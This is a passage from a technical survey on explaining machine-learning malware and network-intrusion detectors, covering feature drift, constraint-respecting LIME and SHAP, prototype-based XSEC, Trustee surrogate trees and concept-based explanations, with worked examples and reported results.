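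Here $p_j$ is the result of a significance test. The indicator is +1 if the feature points to malware, −1 if it points to harmless software, and 0 if there is no reliable link. For a feature that is either present or absent, $2\,\mathrm{AUC}_j - 1$ equals the share of malware that has the feature minus the share of harmless software that has it.

The stability score, β, measures drift by comparing the indicators in the training data with those in the next batch. A feature counts +1 if it has the same nonzero indicator in both, −1 if the indicator reverses or is zero in only one, and 0 if it is zero in both. β is the average over all features.

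β correlated with the detectors' F1 scores at 0.72 on EMBER, a set of 1.5 million Windows programs, and at 0.58 on ELSA, a set of Android apps. These figures combine several ways of retraining, including no retraining. Detectors therefore tended to perform worse when the meaning of features had changed since training, although some periods with similar β had quite different F1 scores.

### A worked example

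Minnei and colleagues used their method to explain changes in detection, but it could also help sort changes in explanations. Suppose an old and a new detector both label the same Android app malicious, and the explanation for each lists three features. The table gives invented figures for how common each feature is in malware and in harmless apps, using 1,000 apps of each kind from each period.

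| Feature | Old data (malware, harmless) | New data (malware, harmless) | Indicator | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 40%, 5% | 38%, 5% | +1, then +1 | Both |
| Uses an old cipher | 30%, 10% | 10%, 10% | +1, then 0 | Old only |
| Draws over other apps | 8%, 8% | 35%, 8% | 0, then +1 | New only |
| Reads the device ID | 45%, 15% | 44%, 15% | +1, then +1 | Old only |
| Starts with the phone | 42%, 14% | 43%, 15% | +1, then +1 | New only |

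The two lists contain five different features in total and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2. Drift can explain two of the four differences, because the old cipher no longer distinguishes malware from harmless apps and drawing over other apps now does. Drift doesn't easily explain the other two, since reading the device ID and launching when the phone starts are about as informative as before.

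Without the two features that drifted, the old list contains text messages and the device ID, and the new one contains text messages and launching when the phone starts. Their similarity is 1/3. The next step is to measure the old detector's retraining baseline. If two copies of it also switch between the device ID and launching when the phone starts, the switch is probably ordinary retraining noise between two overlapping features. If they rarely do, the explanation method may be at fault, or the new detector may have learned a combination of features that the indicators don't capture.

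The indicators can also miss a change in how strongly a feature suggests malware. If the share of malware that sends text messages fell from 40% to 12%, while the share of benign apps that do so stayed at 5%, the indicator would stay at +1 even though the feature would be much weaker evidence. Tracking the difference between the two shares, which would fall from 35 to 7 percentage points, would reveal this. Features can also look informative by chance. With 10,000 features, as in the ELSA data, a 5% significance level could produce up to about 500 of these false positives, so a tester should use a stricter level.

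The amount of data alone can change the indicators. Suppose 12% of malware and 10% of harmless apps have some feature. This difference is not statistically significant with 300 apps of each kind, so the indicator is 0, but it is highly significant with 10,000 of each, so the indicator is +1. A tester who compared a small old dataset with a large new one would record drift even though these percentages had not changed. The tester can avoid this by drawing samples of the same size from both periods, with the same mix of malware and harmless apps.

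A company that retrains its malware detector by adding 50,000 new apps to 50,000 old ones changes both the volume and the content of its training data. If it has enough other apps from the old period, it can also train a detector on 100,000 old apps. Comparing that detector with the original isolates the effect of data volume, and comparing it with the updated one isolates the effect of the newer apps.

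## Keeping explanations of network alerts within valid traffic

LIME and SHAP explain a network alert by altering the record behind it and querying the detector on the altered copies, many of which describe traffic that can't exist. Two detectors can agree on all real traffic but disagree on these copies, so the same verdict can get different explanations. Explanations can therefore change between versions of a detector for reasons other than retraining and drift.

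### Impossible records

Network intrusion detectors often analyse flow records, which summarise an exchange between two machines by features such as its protocol, duration and packet sizes. These features constrain one another. For example, a flow that uses the UDP protocol can't have TCP flags, such as the SYN flag that opens a TCP connection, and the largest packet in a flow can't be smaller than the average packet size.

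Standard explainers do not enforce these constraints. LIME's default software divides each numerical feature's range into bins, four by default, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. To make a copy, it picks a bin for each feature at random, independently of the other features, and draws a value from that bin. If ten constraints each held independently in half of the copies, only about one copy in 1,000 would satisfy all ten. SHAP violates the constraints by splicing the alert with background records, as in the hybrid malware files described earlier. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that this splicing is justified only if all the features are independent.

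Training data contains no impossible records, so training does not push a small and a large detector to score them alike. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) tested how much this can matter, using synthetic data from outside security. Their first model used only one of two correlated features. Their second made the same predictions within a region chosen to hold 99.9% of the data, but also used the other feature outside that region. Both models had zero test error. Shapley values based on splicing never ranked the other feature first for the first model, but did so for more than half of 500 inputs for the second.

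### A two-feature example

Suppose two detectors read the same two features of a flow. The first, $t$, is 1 for TCP and 0 for UDP. The second, $s$, is 1 if the SYN flag is set and 0 if not. Detector A's score is $s$, and detector B's score is $t \times s$.

| Flow | t | s | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDP, no flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TCP, no flag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TCP, flag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
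| UDP, flag (impossible) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The detectors agree on every possible flow. Suppose LIME explains the verdict on a TCP flow with the flag, using equal numbers of equally weighted copies from all four rows. Each coefficient is then the average change in score when that feature goes from 0 to 1. For detector A, the coefficient is 1 for the flag and 0 for the protocol. For detector B, both coefficients are 0.5, because each feature raises the score only when the other is present. LIME normally gives closer copies more weight, which raises both of B's coefficients but keeps them equal.

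If LIME uses only the three possible rows, its linear model fits them exactly. For both detectors, the model gives the flag a weight of 1 and the protocol a weight of 0, so the earlier difference came entirely from the impossible row.

### The valid-query theorem

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, generalises this idea. Its method starts with four kinds of written rule:

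- Domain rules limit single features. For example, a duration can't be negative.
- Order rules compare features. The largest packet size must be at least the average, which must be at least the smallest.
- Protocol gates require a field to be zero where it doesn't apply, such as TCP flags in a UDP flow.
- Derived-field rules enforce arithmetic, such as a range that equals the maximum minus the minimum.

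The rule-valid set $V$ contains every record that obeys all the rules. The method also uses a query transcript, which logs an explainer's queries to a detector and the detector's replies. The detector replies with scores for LIME and SHAP, and with gradients for Integrated Gradients. For DeepLIFT, the replies include internal values, because DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a reference input.

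Let $E(f,x;\omega)$ be the explanation of detector $f$'s decision on record $x$, where $\omega$ stands for the explainer's random draws, and let $Q_E(f,x;\omega)$ be the set of records queried. Suppose a second detector $g$ gives the same reply as $f$ to every query within $V$. The theorem is then

$$Q_E(f,x;\omega) \subseteq V \;\Rightarrow\; E(f,x;\omega) = E(g,x;\omega).$$

In words, if the explainer uses only valid records when explaining $f$, it returns exactly the same explanation for $g$. The theorem assumes that the explainer has no other access to the detector. It also assumes that, once the random draws are fixed, each step depends only on the record and the log so far. The proof is by induction on the number of queries:

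1. Before the first query, both logs are empty, so they are equal.
2. Suppose the logs are equal after some number of queries. The explainer's next step depends only on things that are the same in both runs, so it either stops in both or sends the same query in both.
3. If it sends a query, the queried record is in $V$, where $f$ and $g$ give the same reply. The logs therefore remain equal.
4. The run on $f$ stops after finitely many queries. The run on $g$ stops at the same point with the same log, which produces the same explanation.

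A partial converse is that if changing a single reply outside $V$ can change the explanation, agreement inside $V$ is not enough to determine the explanation. The impossible row in the table is an example.

Another version covers explainers that sometimes query invalid records. If both runs use the same random draws, the chance that the explanations differ is at most the chance that a run includes an invalid query. This bound is useful only when invalid queries are extremely rare. For example, if a LIME run uses 5,000 copies and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, 99.3% of runs include at least one invalid copy.

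### Four modified explainers

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of four explanation methods. Two include a repair step that restores the order of related features, sets inapplicable fields to zero and recalculates derived fields before the detector scores a record.

| Method | Change | Are all queries rule-valid? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Picks a protocol, draws discrete features from training records with that protocol, perturbs continuous features and repairs the copy | Yes, for the rules in the repair step |
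| Kernel SHAP | Uses benign records as background and repairs each spliced record | Yes, for the rules in the repair step |
| Integrated Gradients | Starts from a real record near the decision threshold and changes discrete features in whole steps | Not guaranteed |
| DeepLIFT | Uses the same kind of reference record | Not guaranteed |

For tree-based detectors, the modified SHAP uses benign background records but has no repair step, so it doesn't guarantee valid queries either.

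Repair can make two detectors' explanations match without making them accurate. In the two-feature example, suppose Kernel SHAP uses a UDP flow without a flag as its background. When only the flag is known, splicing produces a UDP flow with a flag, and repair removes the flag. The score rises only when both features are known, so SHAP gives each feature 0.5. Both detectors get this explanation, although detector A ignores the protocol. LIME, restricted to the same valid records, gives the protocol a weight of zero.

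Taufiq and colleagues found a similar drawback in ManifoldShap, their method for restricting Shapley queries to a chosen region. For the original model in their synthetic test, ManifoldShap wrongly ranked the unused feature first for 4% of inputs, compared with more than 30% for conditional SHAP, which uses only plausible values for missing features. For the changed model, ManifoldShap ranked that feature first for about 10% of inputs, far fewer than splicing did.

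Upgrading a detector can also change the basis of the modified methods' explanations. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the training record whose score is closest to the detector's threshold as their reference, and a retrained or larger detector may have a different closest record. LIME's copies depend on the training data, so they change when the dataset grows. A tester should keep using the old reference records and sampling data when explaining the new detector.

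### Comparison with implementation invariance

The theorem has a weaker condition on two models than the implementation invariance axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which applies only to networks with equal outputs on all inputs, including impossible ones. Detectors A and B have different outputs on the impossible row, so their explanations can differ without violating the axiom.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, had already proposed a stronger axiom, which requires equal attributions whenever two models agree on all realistic inputs. They showed that conditional SHAP satisfies it. The valid-query theorem falls between the two axioms, because a flow can obey every written rule without resembling real traffic, and two detectors may well disagree on such flows. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define further checks for whether a record resembles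 observed traffic and whether real packets could produce it, but they did not run these checks.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that restricting queries to realistic data requires an additional model, which itself needs validation. Written rules for valid traffic don't need this extra model. They also stay the same when a company retrains its detector, which makes them useful for comparing versions.

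DeepLIFT and LRP violate even the original axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that compute the same function in different ways. With $r(a) = \max(a, 0)$, the networks are

$$f = r\bigl(r(x_1) - 1 - r(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = r\bigl(r(x_1 - 1) - r(x_2)\bigr).$$

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT assigns the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. A larger network could therefore get a different DeepLIFT explanation even if it returned the same score as the smaller one for every input.

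### When scores are only nearly equal

Detectors of different sizes rarely return identical scores on all the queried records, so an upgrade will rarely meet the theorem's condition. Whether nearly equal scores lead to nearly equal explanations depends on the explanation method.

For Shapley values, they do. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models' scores never differ by more than $\delta$, their attributions for $d$ features satisfy

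$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(g,x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\delta.$$

Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output can change by at most $\delta$, so a feature's Shapley value can change by at most $2\delta$. Two features therefore can't swap ranks if their values are more than $4\delta$ apart. For example, suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and four features have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04. The first two must keep their ranks, but the last two can swap.

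For conditional SHAP, $\delta$ has to cover only realistic records, but for ordinary SHAP it has to cover impossible ones too. ManifoldShap's guarantee needs agreement only within its chosen region. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the usual Shapley methods lack this guarantee if the region leaves out any share of the real data.

Even a few records outside the region weaken the bound considerably. Lin and colleagues bound the difference between the two models' averages by $q\delta + 2B(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the records behind one of SHAP's averages that fall inside the region and $B$ is the largest possible score. With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, moving 10% of the records outside raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.209.

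LIME also tolerates small differences between detectors' scores. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough copies, its coefficients depend linearly on the model, so the difference between two detectors' LIME explanations is the LIME explanation of the difference between their scores. With fewer copies, sampling noise can still make the explanations differ.

Integrated Gradients has no comparable guarantee. Suppose a new detector's score is the old one plus $0.001\sin(1000(u - v))$, where $u$ and $v$ are two features, so the scores never differ by more than 0.001. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $u$ and $v$ are equal and the scores are identical, but the new detector's gradient is higher by 1 for $u$ and lower by 1 for $v$. Integrated Gradients therefore adds 1 to the attribution for $u$ and subtracts 1 from the attribution for $v$, while Shapley values can change by at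 most 0.002. The gradients of trained networks are unlikely to differ this much when their scores are so close, but a tester who uses Integrated Gradients should compare gradients as well as scores.

Matching verdicts are even weaker evidence that two models' explanations agree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any two-class classifier, there is another that agrees with it on the label of every input but has almost arbitrary gradients away from the decision boundary. In their tests on German Credit, a non-security dataset, models with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their top five features on average.

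The bound for Shapley values also depends on the largest gap in scores, which may be close to 1 if two detectors disagree on a single unusual flow. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. They expect attributions to stay similar after accurate distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, or quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. After larger changes, each alert may need to be checked. A tester can log the records that SHAP queried, score them with both detectors and find the largest gap. If it is large, the tester can use the log to see which records caused it and whether they could be real traffic.

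### The audit of intrusion detectors

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the ordinary and modified explainers on four intrusion datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. The table gives LIME's repeatability, measured by Jaccard similarity between top features, before and after the modification.

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
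| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

Repeatability fell from 1.0 to an average of 0.575 in six settings, but rose from an average of 0.31 to 0.58 in the other six. All three types of detector scored exactly 1.0 on the same two datasets, which is surprising because LIME samples at random. The paper doesn't report the random seeds, the number of runs or the number of top features compared, so the perfect scores may come from reusing the same random draws.

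The audit measured faithfulness by replacing the top features with their average values and correlating the drop in the detector's score with the features' attributions. LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 on the neural network but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the random forest. SHAP's correlation barely changed on the neural network (0.63 to 0.62) and rose from 0.58 to 0.71 on XGBoost.

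LIME's fall to −0.07 could mean that its modified explanations don't reflect what the neural network uses. But the measure inserts average values, which can also create impossible records, and the audit did not check for them. The measure may therefore favour ordinary LIME, which also draws on the detector's behaviour on such records. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a related problem outside security, where models designed to fool LIME and SHAP on unrealistic inputs also misled two measures of explanation quality. The valid-query theorem covers measures of faithfulness only if their queries are valid too.

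The modified methods agreed with one another more than the ordinary ones did (average rank correlation 0.366 versus 0.217). These averages mix pairs that differ in the detector, the explainer or both. Some of the agreement comes from shared design choices. For example, the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the same network using the same kind of reference record, and their correlation was above 0.9 on three of the four datasets. No reported comparison changes only the model size, data volume or random seed, so the audit measures neither agreement across scales nor a retraining baseline.

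Explanations that use valid queries also take longer. Modified LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, and ordinary LIME about 0.1 seconds. For XGBoost, SHAP's time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to 2 seconds. Modified DeepLIFT took only 7 milliseconds.

### An evaluation on alerts from a security operations centre

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, compared ordinary explainers on alerts from a university security operations centre in Estonia. They used 20,000 groups of alerts to train and test a neural network that classifies each group as important or irrelevant. Analysts at the centre named five features that determine an alert's importance. The table shows results averaged over 2,000 decisions. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among similar alerts with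 the same verdict. The last column gives the share of the analysts' features that each explainer ranked in its top five.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.421 | 0.362 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.025 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 0.177 | 34% |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures. In the 2026 audit, however, ordinary DeepLIFT ranked third of the four methods for faithfulness on the neural network, at 0.51. The studies used different data, networks and measures of faithfulness, so neither ranking necessarily applies to other detectors. DeepLIFT's top scores also don't show that its explanations would stay consistent after an upgrade, since it can explain two networks differently even when they compute the same function. Matching the analysts' five features doesn't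 show this either, because a method that always listed those five would score 100% without using the network.

In this dataset, 34 features measure how similar an alert's attributes are to those of other alerts. Each is −1 if the attribute doesn't apply and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, so no alert can have a value of −0.5. Integrated Gradients can pass through such values between the reference and the alert, and LIME can generate them in its altered copies of the alert. Kalakoti and colleagues do not report checking for invalid values, and they explained only one network. Repeating their evaluation with valid queries, a larger network and copies of both networks trained with different seeds would test scale independence directly on real alerts.

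## Prototype models and surrogate decision trees

LIME and SHAP compute new scores for every decision. XSEC and Trustee limit in advance what an explanation can contain, so it need not get longer when the detector is larger. XSEC is a detector that compares each input with a small set of learned patterns and lists the features behind the best matches. Trustee trains a short decision tree to imitate an existing detector. Researchers have tested both on security models but have not compared small and large versions of the same detector.

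### How XSEC explains its own verdicts

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built XSEC around prototypes, which are learned patterns that each represent one class, such as malicious files. The main tests used ten prototypes per class. XSEC classifies an input in four steps:

1. Each prototype has a mask, a list of zeros and ones that selects some of the input's features. A one keeps the feature's value, and a zero replaces it with the average value in the training data.
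2. A neural network called the encoder turns each selection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. XSEC measures how close each embedding is to its prototype.
4. A final layer combines these similarities into a probability for each class.

If $z_j$ is the embedding for mask $j$ and $p_j$ is the prototype, the similarity is

$$s_j = \log\frac{\lVert z_j - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_j - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

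where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is close to 0 for a distant prototype and rises to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a perfect match.

XSEC explains a verdict using the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class. It scores each feature by summing the similarities of the selected prototypes whose masks include that feature. As an invented example, suppose a PDF detector has three prototypes for malicious files and $\epsilon$ is 0.001.

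| Prototype | Features in its mask | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JavaScript objects, automatic actions | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | JavaScript objects, pages | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | Fonts, file size | 2 | 0.4 |

During the first phase of training, a prototype's similarity has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. If the similarities add up to 3.9 for the malicious prototypes and 0.6 for the benign ones, the file scores 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6 for malicious and 0.6 − 1.95 = −1.35 for benign, which gives a 99% probability that it is malicious. An explanation based on the two best matches gives JavaScript 3.5, automatic actions 2.4 and pages 1.1. Fonts and file size get zero.

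XSEC uses the same masks for every file, so it can give only a limited number of explanations. With ten prototypes per class and the three best matches, only 120 combinations of masks are possible for each class. A much larger encoder would not change that number.

XSEC's verdict depends only on the similarities, which ties the explanation closely to the model. But the feature scores are a summary that leaves out the final layer's weights, which later training adjusts, and all the weaker matches. The scores also treat all features in a mask equally. In the example, the number of pages would score 1.1 even if it had no effect on the encoder's output and the match came entirely from JavaScript.

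### Results on five security tasks

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on datasets with 10,000 to 20,000 examples and 38 to 135 features. The table compares its accuracy with the highest accuracy among four other types of neural network.

| Task | XSEC | Best other network |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 98.95% | 99.85% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% |
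| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 100% |

XSEC averages 97.33%, about 1.1 percentage points below the average of the best alternatives. Shreekumar and colleagues call this a minimal compromise, but on PDFs XSEC's error rate is seven times as high as the best alternative's (1.05% against 0.15%).

They also compared XSEC's explanations with those of other methods. The next table gives their results for the PDF data. Repeatability is the share of the top ten features that two runs had in common. A higher sparsity score means the explanation concentrates on fewer features. The times are for the whole test set of about 2,000 files.

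| Method | Repeatability | Sparsity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSEC | 1.0 | 0.909 | 3.4 |
| Saliency maps | 1.0 | 0.859 | 0.7 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 0.952 | 2.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.904 | 10.9 |
| Occlusion | 1.0 | 0.841 | 74.7 |
| LIME | 0.116 | 0.785 | 194 |
| SHAP | 0.170 | 0.942 | 402 |
| LEMNA | 0.381 | 0.970 | 2,297 |

XSEC was much faster than the black-box methods, but saliency maps, which use only the gradient at the input, were even faster on all five datasets. SHAP and Guided Grad-CAM, another gradient method, gave sparser explanations than XSEC on all five. Six of the ten methods that Shreekumar and colleagues compared with XSEC were also perfectly repeatable. LIME did little better than chance on the PDFs, where two random lists of ten features out of 135 would share 7% on average.

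Three tests measured fidelity, the degree to which the listed features drive the prediction. The first kept those features and randomised the rest, which should preserve the prediction. XSEC did best on the PDF, network intrusion and network attack data. The second copied the listed features into an example from another class, which should change that example's prediction to match the original's. XSEC did best on network intrusion and was competitive on the other datasets.

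The third test randomised the listed features and kept the rest, which should change the verdict. Occlusion did best, probably because it finds important features in nearly the same way as this test does. An analyst who wants to know which elements to remove from a file might therefore prefer occlusion, even though it takes longer.

### Retraining XSEC

XSEC's perfect repeatability applies to a single trained model. Shreekumar and colleagues also trained versions with different numbers of prototypes or features, and versions with parts of the training objective removed. They measured the accuracy and explanation quality of these versions, but not whether two versions explained the same file in the same way. They also report no comparison in which only the random seed, the encoder's size or the data volume changed.

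Retraining may produce different masks because of the training objective, which penalises masks that select many features and masks that resemble one another. If two features always match, as count_js and count_javascript might, a mask that includes both is penalised more than a mask with only one. Which of the two is selected may depend on chance, so two separately trained copies of the detector could list different features for the same file.

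Ties could add to the disagreement. Features that appear in the same masks should have equal scores, but training only pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1. Two features with mask values of 0.999 and 0.998 would be ranked in a meaningless order that could reverse in the next version. A tester should round the mask values and count equal scores as ties before comparing lists.

Upgrades may also add prototypes to XSEC. With three prototypes per class, the PDF detector labelled every file malicious. Its accuracy was 90% with five, 98.95% with ten and 99.8% with thirty, so a company that wants more accuracy has a reason to add prototypes. Thirty prototypes allow 4,060 combinations of three masks, compared with 120 for ten. More prototypes did not generally make the explanations more faithful, and on the two network datasets fidelity became quite poor.

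In another test, Shreekumar and colleagues increased the number of features in the Windows malware data from 100 to 500 and the number of prototypes per class from 10 to 50. Accuracy rose from 94.79% to 96.36%, and the sparsity scores hardly changed. But those scores are relative to the number of features, so an explanation with the same score can list 50 features instead of 10. Shreekumar and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features before training.

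### Imitating a detector with a tree

Trustee works with detectors that already exist. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it to need only a detector's predictions, so it can explain a model of any type or size. Its output is a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests on features that leads to a verdict. Trustee builds the tree as follows, with the suggested settings in brackets:

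1. It collects the detector's predictions for the training data.
2. It draws a random sample of the data (30%) and trains a tree on part of the sample to reproduce the predictions.
3. It finds examples in the rest of the sample on which the tree and the detector disagree. It adds these to the data again with the detector's predictions, so later trees are more likely to train on them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 (50 times) and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which here means the closest match to the detector's predictions.
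5. It prunes this tree to the branches that handle the most examples (ten branches).
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 (ten times) and outputs the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

The number of branches sets the length of the explanation, whatever the size of the detector. The user can ask for more branches, but a new run usually starts from a different tree, so the longer explanation may not extend the shorter one.

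### A shortcut in VPN traffic

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to examine a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic. The network reads 784 bytes from each session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that matched all the network's decisions on the test data.

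The tree exposed a flaw in the training data. All the non-VPN recordings included Ethernet headers, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN sessions (6 for TCP or 17 for UDP) and part of a hardware address in the other sessions. Checking whether this byte was at most 17 separated nearly all the sessions without using anything specific to VPNs.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble the same bytes in non-VPN sessions. If the network had followed the same rules as the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN session. The table shows the network's average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, after this change and after changes to longer stretches of data.

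| Bytes changed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, because the network could use other bytes that separated the classes just as well. The tree had correctly shown a problem in the headers, but the network did not need the three bytes the tree tested. A tree for a retrained network could test three other header bytes, even if both networks relied on the same broad set of shortcuts. Perfect fidelity on ordinary test data would not reveal this.

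One of XSEC's explanations may reflect a similar shortcut. In its network intrusion data, most benign flows have a minimum time-to-live (a counter that falls as a packet passes through routers) of 31, while attacks typically have higher values. XSEC ranked this feature among its top three for two example flows. LIME and SHAP, applied to a different network, ranked it between 8th and 31st. Shreekumar and colleagues count the higher rank in XSEC's favour, though they note that the pattern is specific to this dataset.

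In another intrusion dataset, Jacobs and colleagues found that time-to-live separated attacks from benign traffic only because the attacking machines were outside the test network. XSEC also misclassified an attack with a time-to-live of 31 and a benign flow with a time-to-live of 254. If XSEC's pattern has a similar cause, a detector trained on more varied traffic should rely less on time-to-live, and its explanations should change.

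### How short a tree can be

A single decision tree can reproduce some detectors exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that one tree can replace any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees and give the same output for every input. Their method finds the smallest such tree. If two forests of different sizes compute the same function, their smallest equivalent trees are the same size.

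The smallest exact tree can still be far too large to read. Suppose a detector labels a file malicious when at least 11 of 21 warning signs are present. An exact tree needs at least 705,432 endpoints, because it must cover every way the count can reach 11 signs present or 11 absent. If the signs are independent and each appears in half of all files, a six-endpoint tree that takes a majority vote among three of the signs matches the detector on only 63% of files. A linear model can express the full rule with 21 equal weights. The size of a tree therefore depends on the kind of rule the detector has learned, and a detector with more parameters does not always need a larger tree.

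In *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) measured the trade-off between length and fidelity for neural networks. One of their detectors was Kitsune, which learns what normal traffic looks like and scores how far new traffic departs from it. They explained its scores on traffic from a Mirai malware attack. A fidelity of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average score.

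| Tree for Kitsune | Nodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 133,377 | 0.786 |
| Ten branches | 37 | 0.721 |
| Three branches | 19 | 0.697 |

Pruning removed more than 99.9% of the nodes but lowered fidelity by less than 0.09. Most of the mismatch was already there in the full tree.

Trustee did worse on two other detectors. Its fidelity was zero for HELAD, even with a tree of 26,289 nodes, and −1.365 for HorusEye, which is worse than predicting the average. Kumar and Thing suggest that complex network designs are harder to imitate and recommend simpler ones. But the detectors differ in many other ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of model size. Pruning also produced an anomaly for a fourth detector, ENIDrift. Its full tree had only three endpoints, so a limit of ten branches should have left it unchanged, but pruning left only one endpoint and lowered fidelity from 0.715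 to about zero.

Jacobs and colleagues had reported much higher fidelity for Kitsune on the same attack, 0.99 before pruning and 0.94 with three branches. Their tree relied on the number of packets from each sender, while the first test in Kumar and Thing's tree used a correlation between two streams of packet sizes. The two teams ran Kitsune separately and sampled the traffic differently, so the discrepancy could come from the detector, the sample or Trustee's random choices. An operator with both explanations would not know which of these was responsible.

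### Agreement between trees

Trustee's last step selects the tree whose verdicts agree most with those of the other trees. Two trees can agree on every file without testing any of the same features, for example if one tests count_js and the other count_javascript. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without this last step on a random forest that recognises 13 kinds of attack. The trees generally agreed with one another, although average agreement fell to about 80% for a few. These figures don't show how often the trees used the same features.

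Kumar and Thing ran Trustee and SHAP three times on each detector and measured the average share of the top ten features that two runs had in common.

| Detector | Trustee | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| HorusEye | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ENIDrift | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| HELAD | 0.200 | not available |

Kumar and Thing conclude that Trustee is more stable than SHAP, but these figures slightly favour SHAP. Their SHAP scores are averages over many packets, which makes them steadier than explanations of single decisions. Trustee's perfect score for HorusEye is misleading because, although Trustee returned the same features each time, its trees had negative fidelity. ENIDrift's low scores may be related to its inputs, which are 200 learned numbers with no individual meaning. An analyst learns little from an explanation that names the 44th of these numbers, which may represent something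 else after retraining.

A surrogate can also hide what a larger model adds. *Faithful to What?* (2025) compared neural networks outside security with linear surrogates. Some surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real data less accurately than the network. In some cases they were also less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

The same thing could happen with trees. Suppose a tree matches an old detector on 95% of files, and a larger new detector matches the old one on 97%. The tree must then match the new detector on at least 92%. A company could keep the tree and report high fidelity, but the tree might be wrong about the 3% of files where the detectors disagree, which are the files that made the upgrade worthwhile.

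### Concepts instead of branches

A more recent method, *Agua*, explains a detector with concepts named in words. Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that trees remain hard to read even after pruning. Trustee's tree for a system that selects video quality had 195 decision nodes, and 61 after pruning. To explain a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, Agua uses ten concepts, such as "payload anomalies" and "high request rates".

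A language model drafts the concepts from a survey of the field, and the operator edits them. The language model then describes sample inputs, and software rates the similarity of each description to each concept as low, medium or high. Agua trains a small network to predict these ratings from the detector's internal representation of an input. It then trains a linear layer to reproduce the detector's verdict from the predicted ratings, and the layer's weights give each concept's contribution.

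| System | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detection | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Video quality | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |

The figures are the share of decisions that each method reproduced. The attack detector is the only security model, and its gap between the pruned tree and Agua is small, about ten of the 450 test flows.

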